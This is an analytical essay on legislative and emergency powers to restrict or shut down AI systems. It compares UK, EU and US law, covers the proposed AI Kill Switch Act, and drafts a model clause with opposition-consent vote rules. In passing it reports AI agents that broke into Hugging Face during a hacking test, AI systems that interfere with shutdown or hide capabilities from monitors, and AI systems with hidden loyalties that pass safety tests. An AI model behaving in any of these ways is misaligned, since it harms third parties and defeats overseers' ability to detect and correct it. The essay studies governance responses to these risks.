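Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Disruption to supplies of money or energy, or to communications, counts, so a large attack by AI agents could qualify. The government can then make emergency regulations that do anything an act of Parliament could do, with some exceptions such as amending the Human Rights Act. It can use them to ban activities and confiscate property, and so to close a data centre.

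The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and in any case after thirty days. Ministers may then make new ones. Each approval needs only a simple majority, and Labour won 63% of the seats in the House of Commons in 2024. The House of Lords is a better check because no party has a majority there and the Commons cannot overrule it on these regulations, as it can on most bills. No British government has used these powers, even during the pandemic, when ministers relied instead on public health law and a special statute.

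Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose AI models. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk across the EU, the Commission can require a developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Parliament does not vote on these measures. It can dismiss the whole Commission, but only by two-thirds of the votes cast, so here too the high threshold applies to those who want to stop the executive.

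| Power | To begin | To continue | To end against the executive's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergency | President | President's yearly notice | Two-thirds of both houses |
| US Defense Production Act | President | Act of Congress by a set date; usually 60 senators to end debate | Let the Act lapse, or two-thirds of both houses |
| US export control letter | Commerce Department | No vote | Court ruling, or two-thirds of both houses |
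| UK emergency regulations | Ministers | More than half in both houses; new regulations after 30 days | Either house refuses approval; both houses can revoke |
| EU measures against an AI model | Commission | No vote | Court ruling |

### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

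The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) works as follows.

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples are unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, and an AI system hiding its capabilities from a monitoring mechanism.
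2. The Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", up to a full shutdown. Defying the order costs up to $20 million a day.
3. The Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
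5. The company has sixty days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

The orders have no end date and Congress never votes on them, so the bill has no renewal rule. The bill does require that an incident has already happened, which resembles Ackerman's condition that only an actual attack can start an emergency. But the Secretary decides whether an incident happened, and the incidents that count include hiding a capability, which is much less serious than a deadly accident.

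The other two bills would impose a pause directly. Shayne Heffernan describes both in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece strongly opposed to them. According to Heffernan, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions, including federal approval of AI products before release and a local veto over each site.

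The freeze would continue without a vote until a new act of Congress ended it. Forty-one senators could usually block that act, and so could a president if Congress failed to override the veto. A minority could therefore keep the freeze in place, though the sponsors presumably want the industry to press for the missing laws.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause the training and modification of every AI system built with 10^25 or more computing operations. According to Heffernan, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had filled all its posts and published safety rules. The executive would largely control that date, and a president could prolong the pause by delaying the hiring. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence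 Ban* that only another act of Congress could reverse it.

All three bills were still in committee in November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest in both parties, but also doubt about what can pass while a Republican president faces a Democratic Congress.

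### The case for acting without a vote

The Kill Switch bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents were involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026 and began during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI traced it to its agents only on 20 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

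No legislature could have debated and voted in those three days. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argued that no current law guarantees that a company can shut down a system that escapes its control. Both points are reasons to give somebody the authority to act at once.

The incident is a weaker argument for this bill. The bill covers only incidents that take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack started in a test with an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast notes this mismatch. A government lawyer could argue that breaking into another company was no longer part of the test, but the bill's wording leaves that open to dispute. Officials must also know whose system to shut down, and OpenAI itself needed a week after the attack to work that out.

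The need for speed justifies issuing an order before a vote, but not keeping it in force for months without one. Congress can move fairly quickly on a single question. Members introduced the first resolution against the border emergency on 22 February 2019, and it had passed both houses by 14 March. Ackerman's scheme would let the executive act alone for one or two weeks. Either limit would have covered the whole Hugging Face attack, and two weeks would also have covered the time between the two Commerce letters.

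A better argument for long orders is that a model officials consider dangerous may return to use with its faults uncorrected when a shutdown order lapses, whereas the police must release or charge suspects when a detention power lapses. Legislators may also be unable to judge the technical evidence, or even to see it if it is secret. These are reasons to choose the length of each period carefully and to give legislators expert advice. They don't show that a minister is especially able to judge when an emergency has ended, and the Hungarian government repeatedly concluded that its emergencies had not ended.

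### When fewer people have to cooperate

The main reason to fear such authority comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A leader needs soldiers, police, officials and engineers to seize or keep power, and many attempts fail because some of these people refuse to help. Advanced AI could do their work, so a very small group might no longer need their consent, even in an established democracy.

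"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with hidden loyalties, which pass safety tests and later act for the people who planted them. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gain power step by step.

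Emergency authority over AI could help with the first and third of these. A government that can order a company to remove a model's safety limits could obtain a system that carries out orders a human official would question. If it can also shut models down, it could leave itself and chosen partners with the only advanced systems in use. Officials have already considered the first kind of order, in the February threat against Anthropic, and used something like the second, in the June exemptions. Neither case amounts to an attempt to seize power, but such an attempt would use the same legal tools.

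The argument also gives a reason to doubt vote thresholds themselves. A government that carries on as before after parliament refuses to renew an emergency still needs police officers, tax officials and army commanders to enforce its lapsed decrees. Normally they will not, or they fear punishment if they do. In Hungary the decrees depended on such people, including the commanders in hospitals and the tax officials who prepared Orbán's letter to parents. If AI systems loyal to the head of government did this work, he could ignore the vote, whether the threshold was 60% or 80%.

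A serious objection to weak emergency authority is that a state that cannot switch off an AI company's systems has little defence against the company. Davidson and his co-authors are as worried about the heads of AI companies as about heads of government. The objection is persuasive for a power to stop a system, but much less so for a power to take over or direct one. The Kill Switch bill gives only the power to stop systems. Even that power needs a safeguard against selective use, since a government could shut down its critics' systems and leave its own running. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers, and selective shutdowns would defeat the purpose of doing so.

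Their argument also depends on AI systems that can replace people across much of a government and its armed forces, and on leaders who choose to use them that way. Nobody can be sure how soon this will happen, if it does. But emergency laws tend to last. The US president still uses powers that Congress granted in 1950 for the Korean War, so an AI law passed now may well apply to far more capable systems.

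### Which parties could meet a threshold

The table shows how many outside votes the largest party or alliance would need if it governed and every member attended. By 2 December, the Democrats had won at least 259 House seats, with three undecided (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Their Senate total includes two independents (Yeni Şafak, *Democrats expand House control as more midterm races called*). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The other rows give the result of the named election and leave out later by-elections and defections.

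| Chamber and election | Largest party or alliance | Seats | Share | Outside votes at 60% | At two-thirds | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House, November 2026 | Democrats | 259 of 435 | 59.5% | 2 | 31 | 89 |
| US Senate, November 2026 | Democrats and allies | 56 of 100 | 56.0% | 4 | 11 | 24 |
| UK House of Commons, July 2024 | Labour | 411 of 650 | 63.2% | 0 | 23 | 109 |
| Japan, lower house, February 2026 | Liberal Democratic Party | 316 of 465 | 68.0% | 0 | 0 | 56 |
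| India, lower house, 2024 | National Democratic Alliance | 293 of 543 | 54.0% | 33 | 69 | 142 |
| South Korea, April 2024 | Democratic Party and its sister list | 175 of 300 | 58.3% | 5 | 25 | 65 |
| Germany, Bundestag, February 2025 | Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | 208 of 630 | 33.0% | 170 | 212 | 296 |
| France, National Assembly, July 2024 | New Popular Front | about 180 of 577 | 31% | about 167 | about 205 | about 282 |
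| China, National People's Congress | Communist Party and the parties it leads | all, about 2,980 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 60% threshold would not stop Labour from approving emergency powers alone, because it won 63% of the seats. It did so with about 34% of the vote, a larger seat bonus than Fidesz ever received. The US House Democrats could also meet the threshold alone if they won two of the three undecided seats, and South Korea's Democratic Party was five seats short of it.

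Japan's Liberal Democrats have enough seats to meet a two-thirds threshold on their own in the lower house. At an 80% threshold, they would need 56 votes from other parties. Their coalition with the Japan Innovation Party holds 352 seats and would need 20 more. But the Liberal Democrats had only 101 of the 248 seats in the upper house after the 2025 election, so a rule requiring two-thirds in both houses would leave them 65 votes short there.

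In Germany and France, no single party comes close to any of these thresholds. Even the German coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, with 328 seats, would need 92 more votes for two-thirds. A high threshold in either country would force parties to negotiate, but it might also let a few of them block emergency powers when they are justified. The French alliance was an electoral pact that has since split, so its row overstates any party's strength.

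In the United States, the president, who holds the emergency powers, does not belong to the largest party in Congress. If continuing an emergency required 60% of each house, Trump would need 16 votes from outside his party in the Senate and 85 to 88 in the House, depending on the three undecided seats. Under the existing rule, his opponents have to find the votes to end an emergency. Under the 60% rule, a Democratic president with the same Congress would need four outside votes in the Senate and at most two in the House.

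No vote threshold in China's National People's Congress can restrain the Communist Party's leaders, because the party controls who becomes a deputy and the eight small legal parties accept its leadership. Constitutional amendments require the votes of two-thirds of all deputies. In March 2018 the deputies removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. The Congress's Standing Committee can declare a nationwide state of emergency, but its members depend on the same party, so requiring 99% of them to agree would not restrain the party's leaders either.

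## Vote rules that one party cannot meet alone

In Hungary's 199-seat parliament, Ackerman's escalating threshold would require 120 votes (60%), then 140 (70%), then 160 (80%). The Fidesz alliance and Tisza could each have passed the first renewal alone, but both would eventually have needed opposition votes.

| Party or alliance | Seats | Outside votes at 60% | At 70% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
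| Fidesz alliance, 2018 | 133 | 0 | 7 | 27 |
| Fidesz alliance, 2022 | 135 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Tisza, 2026 | 141 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Under Ackerman's timetable, the 70% vote comes four or five months after parliament first approves an emergency, and the 80% vote comes two months later. The first state of danger in 2020 lasted just over three months, so the alliance could have authorised all of it alone. The second began that November, and to keep its decrees in force the government would have needed seven votes from outside the alliance by March or April 2021 and 27 by May or June.

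The governing party might not have had to concede much to get seven more votes, since the Coronavirus Act had passed with 137, only three short of 70%. Only the 80% step would clearly have forced it to bargain with parties that opposed it.

Even the 80% step would in effect have required only two-thirds if two-thirds of parliament could repeal it. The alliance could have looked for 27 outside votes, but it would presumably have used its own 133 to abolish the requirement instead.

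### Making the rule hard to repeal

International IDEA's *Designing Resistance* (2023) treats Hungary's repealed four-fifths rule as a basic drafting error, and recommends that repealing a rule that sets a higher threshold should require that same threshold. It concedes that nobody can know whether this would have stopped Fidesz. Under this recommendation, changing any of the steps in Ackerman's scheme, or the rule on changing them, would take 160 votes.

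Such protection is dangerous if one party can write it alone. Rogers and Bisarya, in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, use "harpooning" for changes that are easy to make but nearly impossible to undo. Tisza could use its 141 seats to give ministers very wide emergency powers and then require 160 votes to take them away. Requiring as many votes to adopt the protection as to remove it would stop Tisza from doing this alone, because it would need 19 outside votes at the start.

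A constitution can also make the majority wait for an election. In the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden, one parliament passes a constitutional amendment and the next must confirm it. International IDEA prefers this to a supermajority because a party cannot change the rules until its opponents have competed again under the old ones.

In Hungary, this would have worked for only some amendments. The Ninth Amendment of December 2020 would have waited for the parliament elected in 2022, in which the alliance again had enough seats to confirm it. The Tenth, which allowed a state of danger because of a war in a neighboring country, would have waited until 2026, when Fidesz had 52 seats. But the country would have gone four years without a rule that the opposition might reasonably have accepted in some form.

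To avoid that, Rogers and Bisarya suggest two routes for changing the rule. A majority that includes a set share of the opposition could change it at once, or a majority in one parliament could pass the change and the next parliament confirm it after an election. The government could then have added its new ground for declaring an emergency in May 2022 by negotiating, as it had over the terrorism amendment in 2016.

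Some constitutions also require a referendum. In Ghana, changing an entrenched provision requires consultation with the Council of State, votes in parliament, a referendum and the president's assent. A popular government may win the referendum, particularly if it holds the vote during the emergency, when its opponents struggle to campaign. It may also avoid the amendment procedure by replacing the whole constitution, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela. The rule therefore also has to cover new constitutions, and the referendum should wait until the emergency is over.

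Ackerman notes that Poland forbids changes to its constitution, election laws and emergency statutes while extraordinary measures are in force. Under that rule, the Hungarian alliance could not have passed the Ninth, Tenth or Fifteenth Amendments when it did, because it had declared a state of danger each time. But it could have ended the emergency for a day to pass them, so the ban would need to continue for some months after an emergency ends.

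Rogers and Bisarya warn against entrenching too many rules. A leader who cannot lawfully change a rule may replace the whole system or break the law. In the Central African Republic, an unamendable limit on presidential terms caused a constitutional crisis when the pandemic made it impossible to hold an election on time. This is a reason to entrench the rules for starting, renewing and ending an emergency, but not the details of every emergency power.

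### Counting opposition votes directly

A constitution can also require the agreement of other parties directly. Thailand's 2017 constitution makes amendments depend on the consent of 20% of the opposition. Applied to emergency votes, with *r* as the required share of opposition members, *N* as the number of seats and *g* as the governing party's seats, the rule gives a majority party this target:

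**outside votes = r × (N − g), rounded up**

Each seat the governing party gains reduces the outside votes it needs by one under an ordinary threshold, but it takes five seats to do that under the 20% rule. The party also always needs at least one outside vote as long as anyone is in opposition. The Fidesz alliance would have needed votes from 14 of the 66 members outside it after the 2018 election and 13 of 64 after 2022. Tisza would need 12 of 58 now.

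Jamaica comes close to this rule through its appointed Senate. The prime minister chooses 13 of the 21 senators and the leader of the opposition chooses eight. Extending a state of public emergency beyond 14 days takes two-thirds of each house, which is 14 votes in the Senate, so the government always needs at least one opposition senator. In 2020 the Jamaica Labour Party won 49 of the 63 seats in the lower house, a larger share than Fidesz or Tisza has ever held, and it still needed an opposition senator's vote to extend an emergency.

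Jamaica's government could not get the vote it needed in November 2022 to extend two emergencies it had declared over violent crime, and it then declared new ones. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held that a series of "rolling proclamations" had circumvented parliament's power over extensions, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Gov’t says it will appeal Supreme Court ruling on SOE* (2025). The claimant told the court that the country had declared three such emergencies in its first 55 years under the constitution and 17 since January 2018.

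Unlike the Hungarian rules, the Senate rule restrained a dominant party. But the government could avoid it by issuing a new proclamation, and the court took two and a half years to find that the government had acted unlawfully.

A governing party can also try to supply the opposition votes through a satellite party. In El Salvador's current Assembly, only six of the 60 deputies are outside Nuevas Ideas, so a 20% rule would require the votes of two of them. Three of the six belong to parties that usually support President Bukele. In China, the eight small legal parties could consent to any measure.

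The law can define the opposition by conduct instead of by name. A party would count as part of the government if it held a ministry, ran on a joint list with the governing party, or supported the government in the last budget or confidence vote. A satellite party could still vote against a budget to qualify as opposition, but requiring consent from a larger share of the opposition makes this harder to exploit. If half of the opposition must consent, the satellite has to be as large as all the real opposition parties together.

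Individual defectors are easier to deal with. The law can fix each member's side at the last election, so that an opposition member who joins the governing party no longer counts as consenting. Members elected for the governing party should never count as opposition. Otherwise a dozen of them could resign from the party and supply the opposition's consent the next day.

A boycott should count as a refusal, so the rule should require a share of all opposition seats, including empty ones. The government then gains nothing if its opponents walk out or if it expels them, a tactic International IDEA lists among those used by governments that weaken democracy. However, opposition members can then block a renewal without attending or giving a reason. Publishing how each member voted, and who stayed away, would at least let voters judge them.

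### Delay and referral to a court

Rogers and Bisarya would let the opposition delay a measure, examine it and organise against it, but not block it. They worry about "one-time majorities", parties that change the basic rules of democracy after winning one election and before facing the voters again. They think a supermajority requirement does little to restrain a party that already has a supermajority. They also think giving a small minority a veto makes government ineffective, which helps the populist leaders the veto is meant to restrain.

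They want time rules that apply only to particular decisions, because slowing all legislation would cause the same frustration. In Sweden, as few as ten members of parliament can delay a bill affecting fundamental rights for a year. In Denmark, 40% of members can delay most bills for twelve days, and a third can send a bill to a referendum.

The Danish rules would not have helped in the Hungarian parliament elected in 2018. Their thresholds of 40 per cent and one-third would have required 80 and 67 of the 199 members, and only 66 were outside the alliance. The opposition most needs minority rights when one party holds two-thirds of the seats, but it cannot then use a right that requires a third of them. It could easily have met Sweden's threshold of ten members.

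Delay can help an opposition. After the Polish opposition won the Senate in 2019, it used the chamber's thirty days to consider each bill to ask the Venice Commission for opinions and organise public resistance. In Colombia, support for a referendum proposed by President Álvaro Uribe fell from 81% to 46% while his opponents delayed it. Blocking urgent debate in March 2020 gained the Hungarian opposition a week but changed nothing in the Coronavirus Act, so the effect of delay depends on whether the public or the government's own members can be persuaded.

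Delaying the first response to an emergency is also dangerous, so Denmark exempts emergency bills. A government could use the exemption by labelling any bill an emergency measure. This problem is easy to solve for renewals. Their expiry date is known in advance, so the law can require the government to submit its request two weeks before then.

A constitution can also give a minority the right to ask a court whether the emergency still exists. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council this once the president has used emergency powers for thirty days. After sixty days, the Council examines the question without being asked. Sixty deputies are about a tenth of the National Assembly, so the opposition could still use this right against a very large majority.

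A dominant party can defeat such a rule by choosing the judges. Even independent judges may take so long that the measure lapses first, as happened to several Hungarian decrees. A deadline would solve the problem of delay if the measure lapsed whenever the court missed it, but a loyal court could still rule quickly for the government.

Letting a minority end the emergency would be simpler, but it is also a kind of supermajority requirement. If any third of the members can end an emergency, it continues only while more than two-thirds are willing to leave it in force. Under this rule, though, opponents have to act, so the government benefits whenever they are slow or divided.

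### Committees run by the opposition

A government that needs opposition votes has more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman saw that his escalating threshold would increase this temptation, so he proposed giving opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the governing party would pick the one it found least objectionable.

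The executive would have to give these committees all its documents immediately, and the committees would decide what to publish. The committees would report to the whole legislature before each renewal, in secret session if necessary. When the emergency ended, an inquiry with an opposition chair and an opposition majority would report within a year.

Parts of this already exist. When Ackerman wrote, Germany's governing Social Democrats chaired only nine of the Bundestag's 21 committees. Ethiopia's constitution, which he cites despite doubts about the country's democracy, requires an emergency inquiry board to publish the names of detainees within a month.

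In Hungary, a committee with an opposition majority would presumably have held the briefing on hospitals and ventilators that the Welfare Committee dropped in May 2020, but it could not have made ministers hand over their documents. The law can give ministers a reason to hand them over by voiding a renewal of emergency powers if the government withheld evidence. The opposition might then keep claiming that evidence was missing, so a judge should settle such disputes within a few days.

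Such a committee cannot outvote a dominant party in the full chamber. It is more useful when the government also needs opposition votes, because members can then refuse renewal until they have seen the evidence.

### Maximum lengths and new declarations

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose that one of the two consuls appoint a dictator, who served for at most six months and could not be reappointed. According to Ackerman, the Romans appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none of them broke this absolute time limit. Poland's modern equivalent is a maximum of ninety days plus one extension of sixty.

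Governments usually get around a time limit by letting the emergency lapse and declaring another, as those of Hungary and Jamaica did. To prevent this, Ackerman proposed lowering the threshold for a new declaration only gradually. But a country may have two unrelated emergencies in succession. If Hungary had been at the 80% step in May 2022, when the government replaced the pandemic emergency with one based on the war, the new declaration would have needed 160 votes from the start.

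It seems better to make the threshold depend on the cause. A new declaration over the same events would start at the step the old one had reached, while a declaration over a new crisis would start at the first step. The government can't be the one to decide whether the cause is new, since it would have an interest in the answer.

Under another Roman safeguard, the consul who made the appointment could not appoint himself. Ackerman thought it impractical to replace an experienced prime minister at the worst moment of a crisis. That objection hardly applies to a narrow power over AI, because one body could declare the emergency and a minister could use the powers. The AI Kill Switch Act gives both tasks to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

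### A more proportional parliament

Ordinary thresholds would work better if seats followed votes more closely. Tisza's share of the 2026 vote would have given it about 109 seats, so it would have needed 11 outside votes to reach a 60% threshold, 31 for 70% and 51 for 80%. The next majority could change the electoral law back, so that law needs the same protection as the emergency rules. A smaller governing party may also rely on satellite parties, though it would need larger ones.

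International IDEA leaves electoral systems out of its proposals because parties nearly always choose them out of habit or self-interest. Gardbaum (2024), in *Democratic Design and the Twin Contemporary Challenges*, also points out that proportional systems represent voters better but can make it hard to form a stable and effective government.

One compromise is semi-parliamentarism, in which voters elect two chambers by different systems, making it unlikely that one party will control both. Only the first chamber can dismiss the cabinet, but the second can veto laws. In Japan, the Liberal Democrats have two-thirds of the lower house but well under half of the upper, so they could not win an emergency vote in both chambers without support from outside the party. This safeguard works only if the emergency law requires both chambers to vote, and a governing party that drafts the law alone may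 leave one of them out.

### A model clause for AI emergencies

The draft below combines several of these rules. It also sets a shorter maximum for the period each vote can authorize, because the government might use a shutdown to favour its allies.

1. **Trigger.** An independent technical board finds that an AI system has caused serious harm or is operating outside its developer's control. Parliament appoints the board by a majority that includes half of the opposition members.
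2. **Powers.** The minister may order a developer to restrict or stop the system. The minister may not order anyone to build, alter or hand over a system. Orders apply equally to government users, except where the committee in point 7 approves an exemption.
3. **First period.** Orders may last 14 days without a vote.
4. **Approval.** A majority of all members of parliament may approve the emergency for up to 60 days.
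5. **Renewal.** Each renewal lasts up to 60 days and needs a majority of all members. That majority must include a quarter of the opposition members for the first renewal and half of them for every later one.
6. **Opposition members.** These are the members elected for parties that neither hold ministries nor ran on a joint list with a party that does, and that did not support the government in its last budget or confidence vote. Their number is fixed on the day the emergency begins. Absences, empty seats and the votes of members who have joined the governing side count as refusals.
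7. **Evidence.** A committee with an opposition chair and majority receives all the evidence within 48 hours and reports before each vote. A renewal is void if a court finds that the government withheld evidence. If the committee misses its deadline, parliament may vote without the report.
8. **New declarations.** A declaration over the same events starts at the step that the previous emergency reached. The board decides whether the events are the same.
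9. **After a failed vote.** Orders against a particular system last another 30 days if the board finds that it is still dangerous. Parliament can use that time to pass an ordinary law about it.
10. **Protection.** Adopting this clause, changing it or creating a similar power elsewhere takes the same vote as a later renewal. Alternatively, a majority in one parliament may pass the change and two-thirds of the next may confirm it. Parliament may not change the clause during an emergency.

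The power to stop systems is narrower than many governments would like. This limit guards against the risk that a leader could use emergency orders to obtain AI systems that obey him personally. Treating the government's and the opposition's AI tools equally should also make it easier to win the opposition's consent. Ackerman argues that a government should have no power to censor in an emergency, partly because censored opponents would vote to end the emergency early just to be able to speak. An opposition party would have a similar incentive if its own AI tools went offline while the government's kept running.

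In a presidential system, the opposition would be everyone outside the president's party, even if they have a majority in the legislature. Ackerman proposes the same definition for his committees. In the US Senate that meets in January 2027, a later renewal would therefore need votes from at least 28 of the 56 senators who are Democrats or their allies.

Point 10 would have to be part of a constitution. The British Parliament can repeal any statute by simple majority, and the US Congress can do so with the president's signature, so an ordinary law in either country could not prevent a later majority from repealing it.

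### Testing the clause on three legislatures

The table is for a chamber of 100 seats in which the largest party governs alone and everyone else is in real opposition. It shows how many outside votes the government needs at each stage, compared with Ackerman's three renewal steps.

| Governing party | Opposition members | Approval | First renewal | Later renewals | Ackerman's 60%, 70% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
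| 40 seats | 60 | 11 | 15 | 30 | 20, 30, 40 |
| 55 seats | 45 | 0 | 12 | 23 | 5, 15, 25 |
| 70 seats | 30 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 0, 0, 10 |

The clause is easier for the minority government to meet than Ackerman's scheme, and harder for the dominant party. If the 40-seat party had a coalition partner with 15 seats, its figures would match the 55-seat party's.

Now suppose there is a real crisis. AI agents keep breaking into hospital networks, and the developer needs eight months to fix the fault. In each vote, 60% of opposition members support the government.

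In the pretext case, the developer fixes a minor fault in the second week, but the government wants to keep a rival's system offline until after an election. Only 10% of the opposition members support keeping it offline.

| Governing party | Real crisis | Pretext |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seats | 76 votes in favour; every vote passes | 14 days: 46 votes in favour, 5 short of the 51 needed for approval |
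| 55 seats | 82 votes in favour; every vote passes | 74 days: 59 votes in favour, but only 4 of the 12 opposition votes needed |
| 70 seats | 88 votes in favour; every vote passes | 74 days: 73 votes in favour, but only 3 of the 8 opposition votes needed |

After the failed vote, the orders could last another 30 days in each case, but only if the board found the system still dangerous. That finding is unlikely once the developer has fixed the system.

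Under Ackerman's scheme, the 40-seat government would lose the 80% vote after about six and a half months, so it could not keep its emergency powers until the real crisis ended. The 70-seat government could use its pretext to hold emergency powers for just as long, since its own members are enough to pass the 70% vote.

These results depend on the assumed levels of support. They also show that, under the clause, a party with a majority can misuse the power for 74 days, which may be long enough to affect an election. A shorter first approval would reduce this danger but would require more votes in a real crisis. If there is no opposition, as in China's National People's Congress, the number of outside votes is zero whatever share the clause requires.

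### Secrecy and technical evidence

Legislators will often have to vote on an AI emergency without seeing all the evidence or being able to judge it, which affects some vote rules much more than others.

| Rule | If the evidence is secret | If the evidence is highly technical |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating threshold | Members vote on trust, and the government has more reason to hide failures | Members tend to follow their party or the government's experts |
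| Opposition consent | Opposition leaders need a confidential briefing | The opposition needs experts of its own |
| Delay or court referral | The public cannot use the extra time well; judges may defer to the government | Judges need expert help, which takes time |
| Opposition-run committee | Members can read the evidence but may be unable to explain their votes | The committee needs staff who can test systems |
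| Fixed maximum length | The end date still applies | The power may end before the fault is fixed |
| Two parliaments or a referendum | Voters cannot judge secret claims | Voters rely on the campaigns |
| Proportional elections | More parties need access, so leaks are likelier | Small parties may lack expertise |

Ackerman noted that much secret information, such as where the police searched last week, soon loses its value. A method for getting around an AI model's safeguards remains dangerous until the developer blocks it, but after that there is usually little reason to keep it out of the committee's final report.

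The company under investigation may be the only one that fully understands its system, and a competitor may have supplied the warning, as reportedly happened before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June. Both companies have an interest in the outcome. The board and the committee therefore need access to the system so that their own experts can repeat the tests.

### Could a small minority block a needed measure?

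In the 70-seat example, 16 of the 30 opposition members could block a later renewal that the other 84 members support. *Majoritarianism and Minoritarianism in the Law of Democracy* (Issacharoff and Pildes, 2024) describes the general problem as a choice between majority domination and a minority veto. International IDEA warns that letting a small group block a large and lasting majority may turn people against democracy. Jamaica's government objected to the ruling on its emergencies on more practical grounds, warning that the decision threatened the state's ability to respond to crises (Johnson, *Emergency appeal*, 2025).

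The clause reduces this risk. No minority can block the power for the first 14 days, or for the next 60 if a majority approves. If 30% of the opposition agrees that the danger is real, the first renewal also passes in all three legislatures, and the power lasts 134 days in total.

After that, a refusal leaves the orders in force for 30 days if the board finds the system still dangerous, and a simple majority can use that time to pass an ordinary law keeping it offline. The opposition can therefore stop the minister from acting alone, but it cannot stop parliament from acting. For this reason, the clause is also compatible with most of Rogers and Bisarya's objections to vetoes.

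A dominant party could also misuse the ordinary route by passing a law against a rival's system. The clause cannot prevent that, but members would have to vote in public on a named system and a stated fault. Hungary's government usually avoided such public votes by ruling by decree.

The opposition might still refuse a renewal out of spite during a crisis that involves new systems every week, when passing a law about each one would be too slow. A country that fears this more than abuse could require votes from a third of the opposition, instead of half, for later renewals. In the 70-seat chamber, the government would then need ten outside votes, the same number as under Ackerman's 80% step.

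Such a clause may be harder to adopt than to design. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's own diagnosis of the problem ruled out his solution. A similar difficulty arises here, because a dominant party has the least reason to adopt a rule that restrains it. The best opportunity comes when each party expects to lose power at some point. In the United States, a Republican president will soon face a Democratic Congress, and either party could control both the presidency and Congress after the 2028 election. Both parties would have something to gain from a limit on the next president, although the current president would have to sign it.
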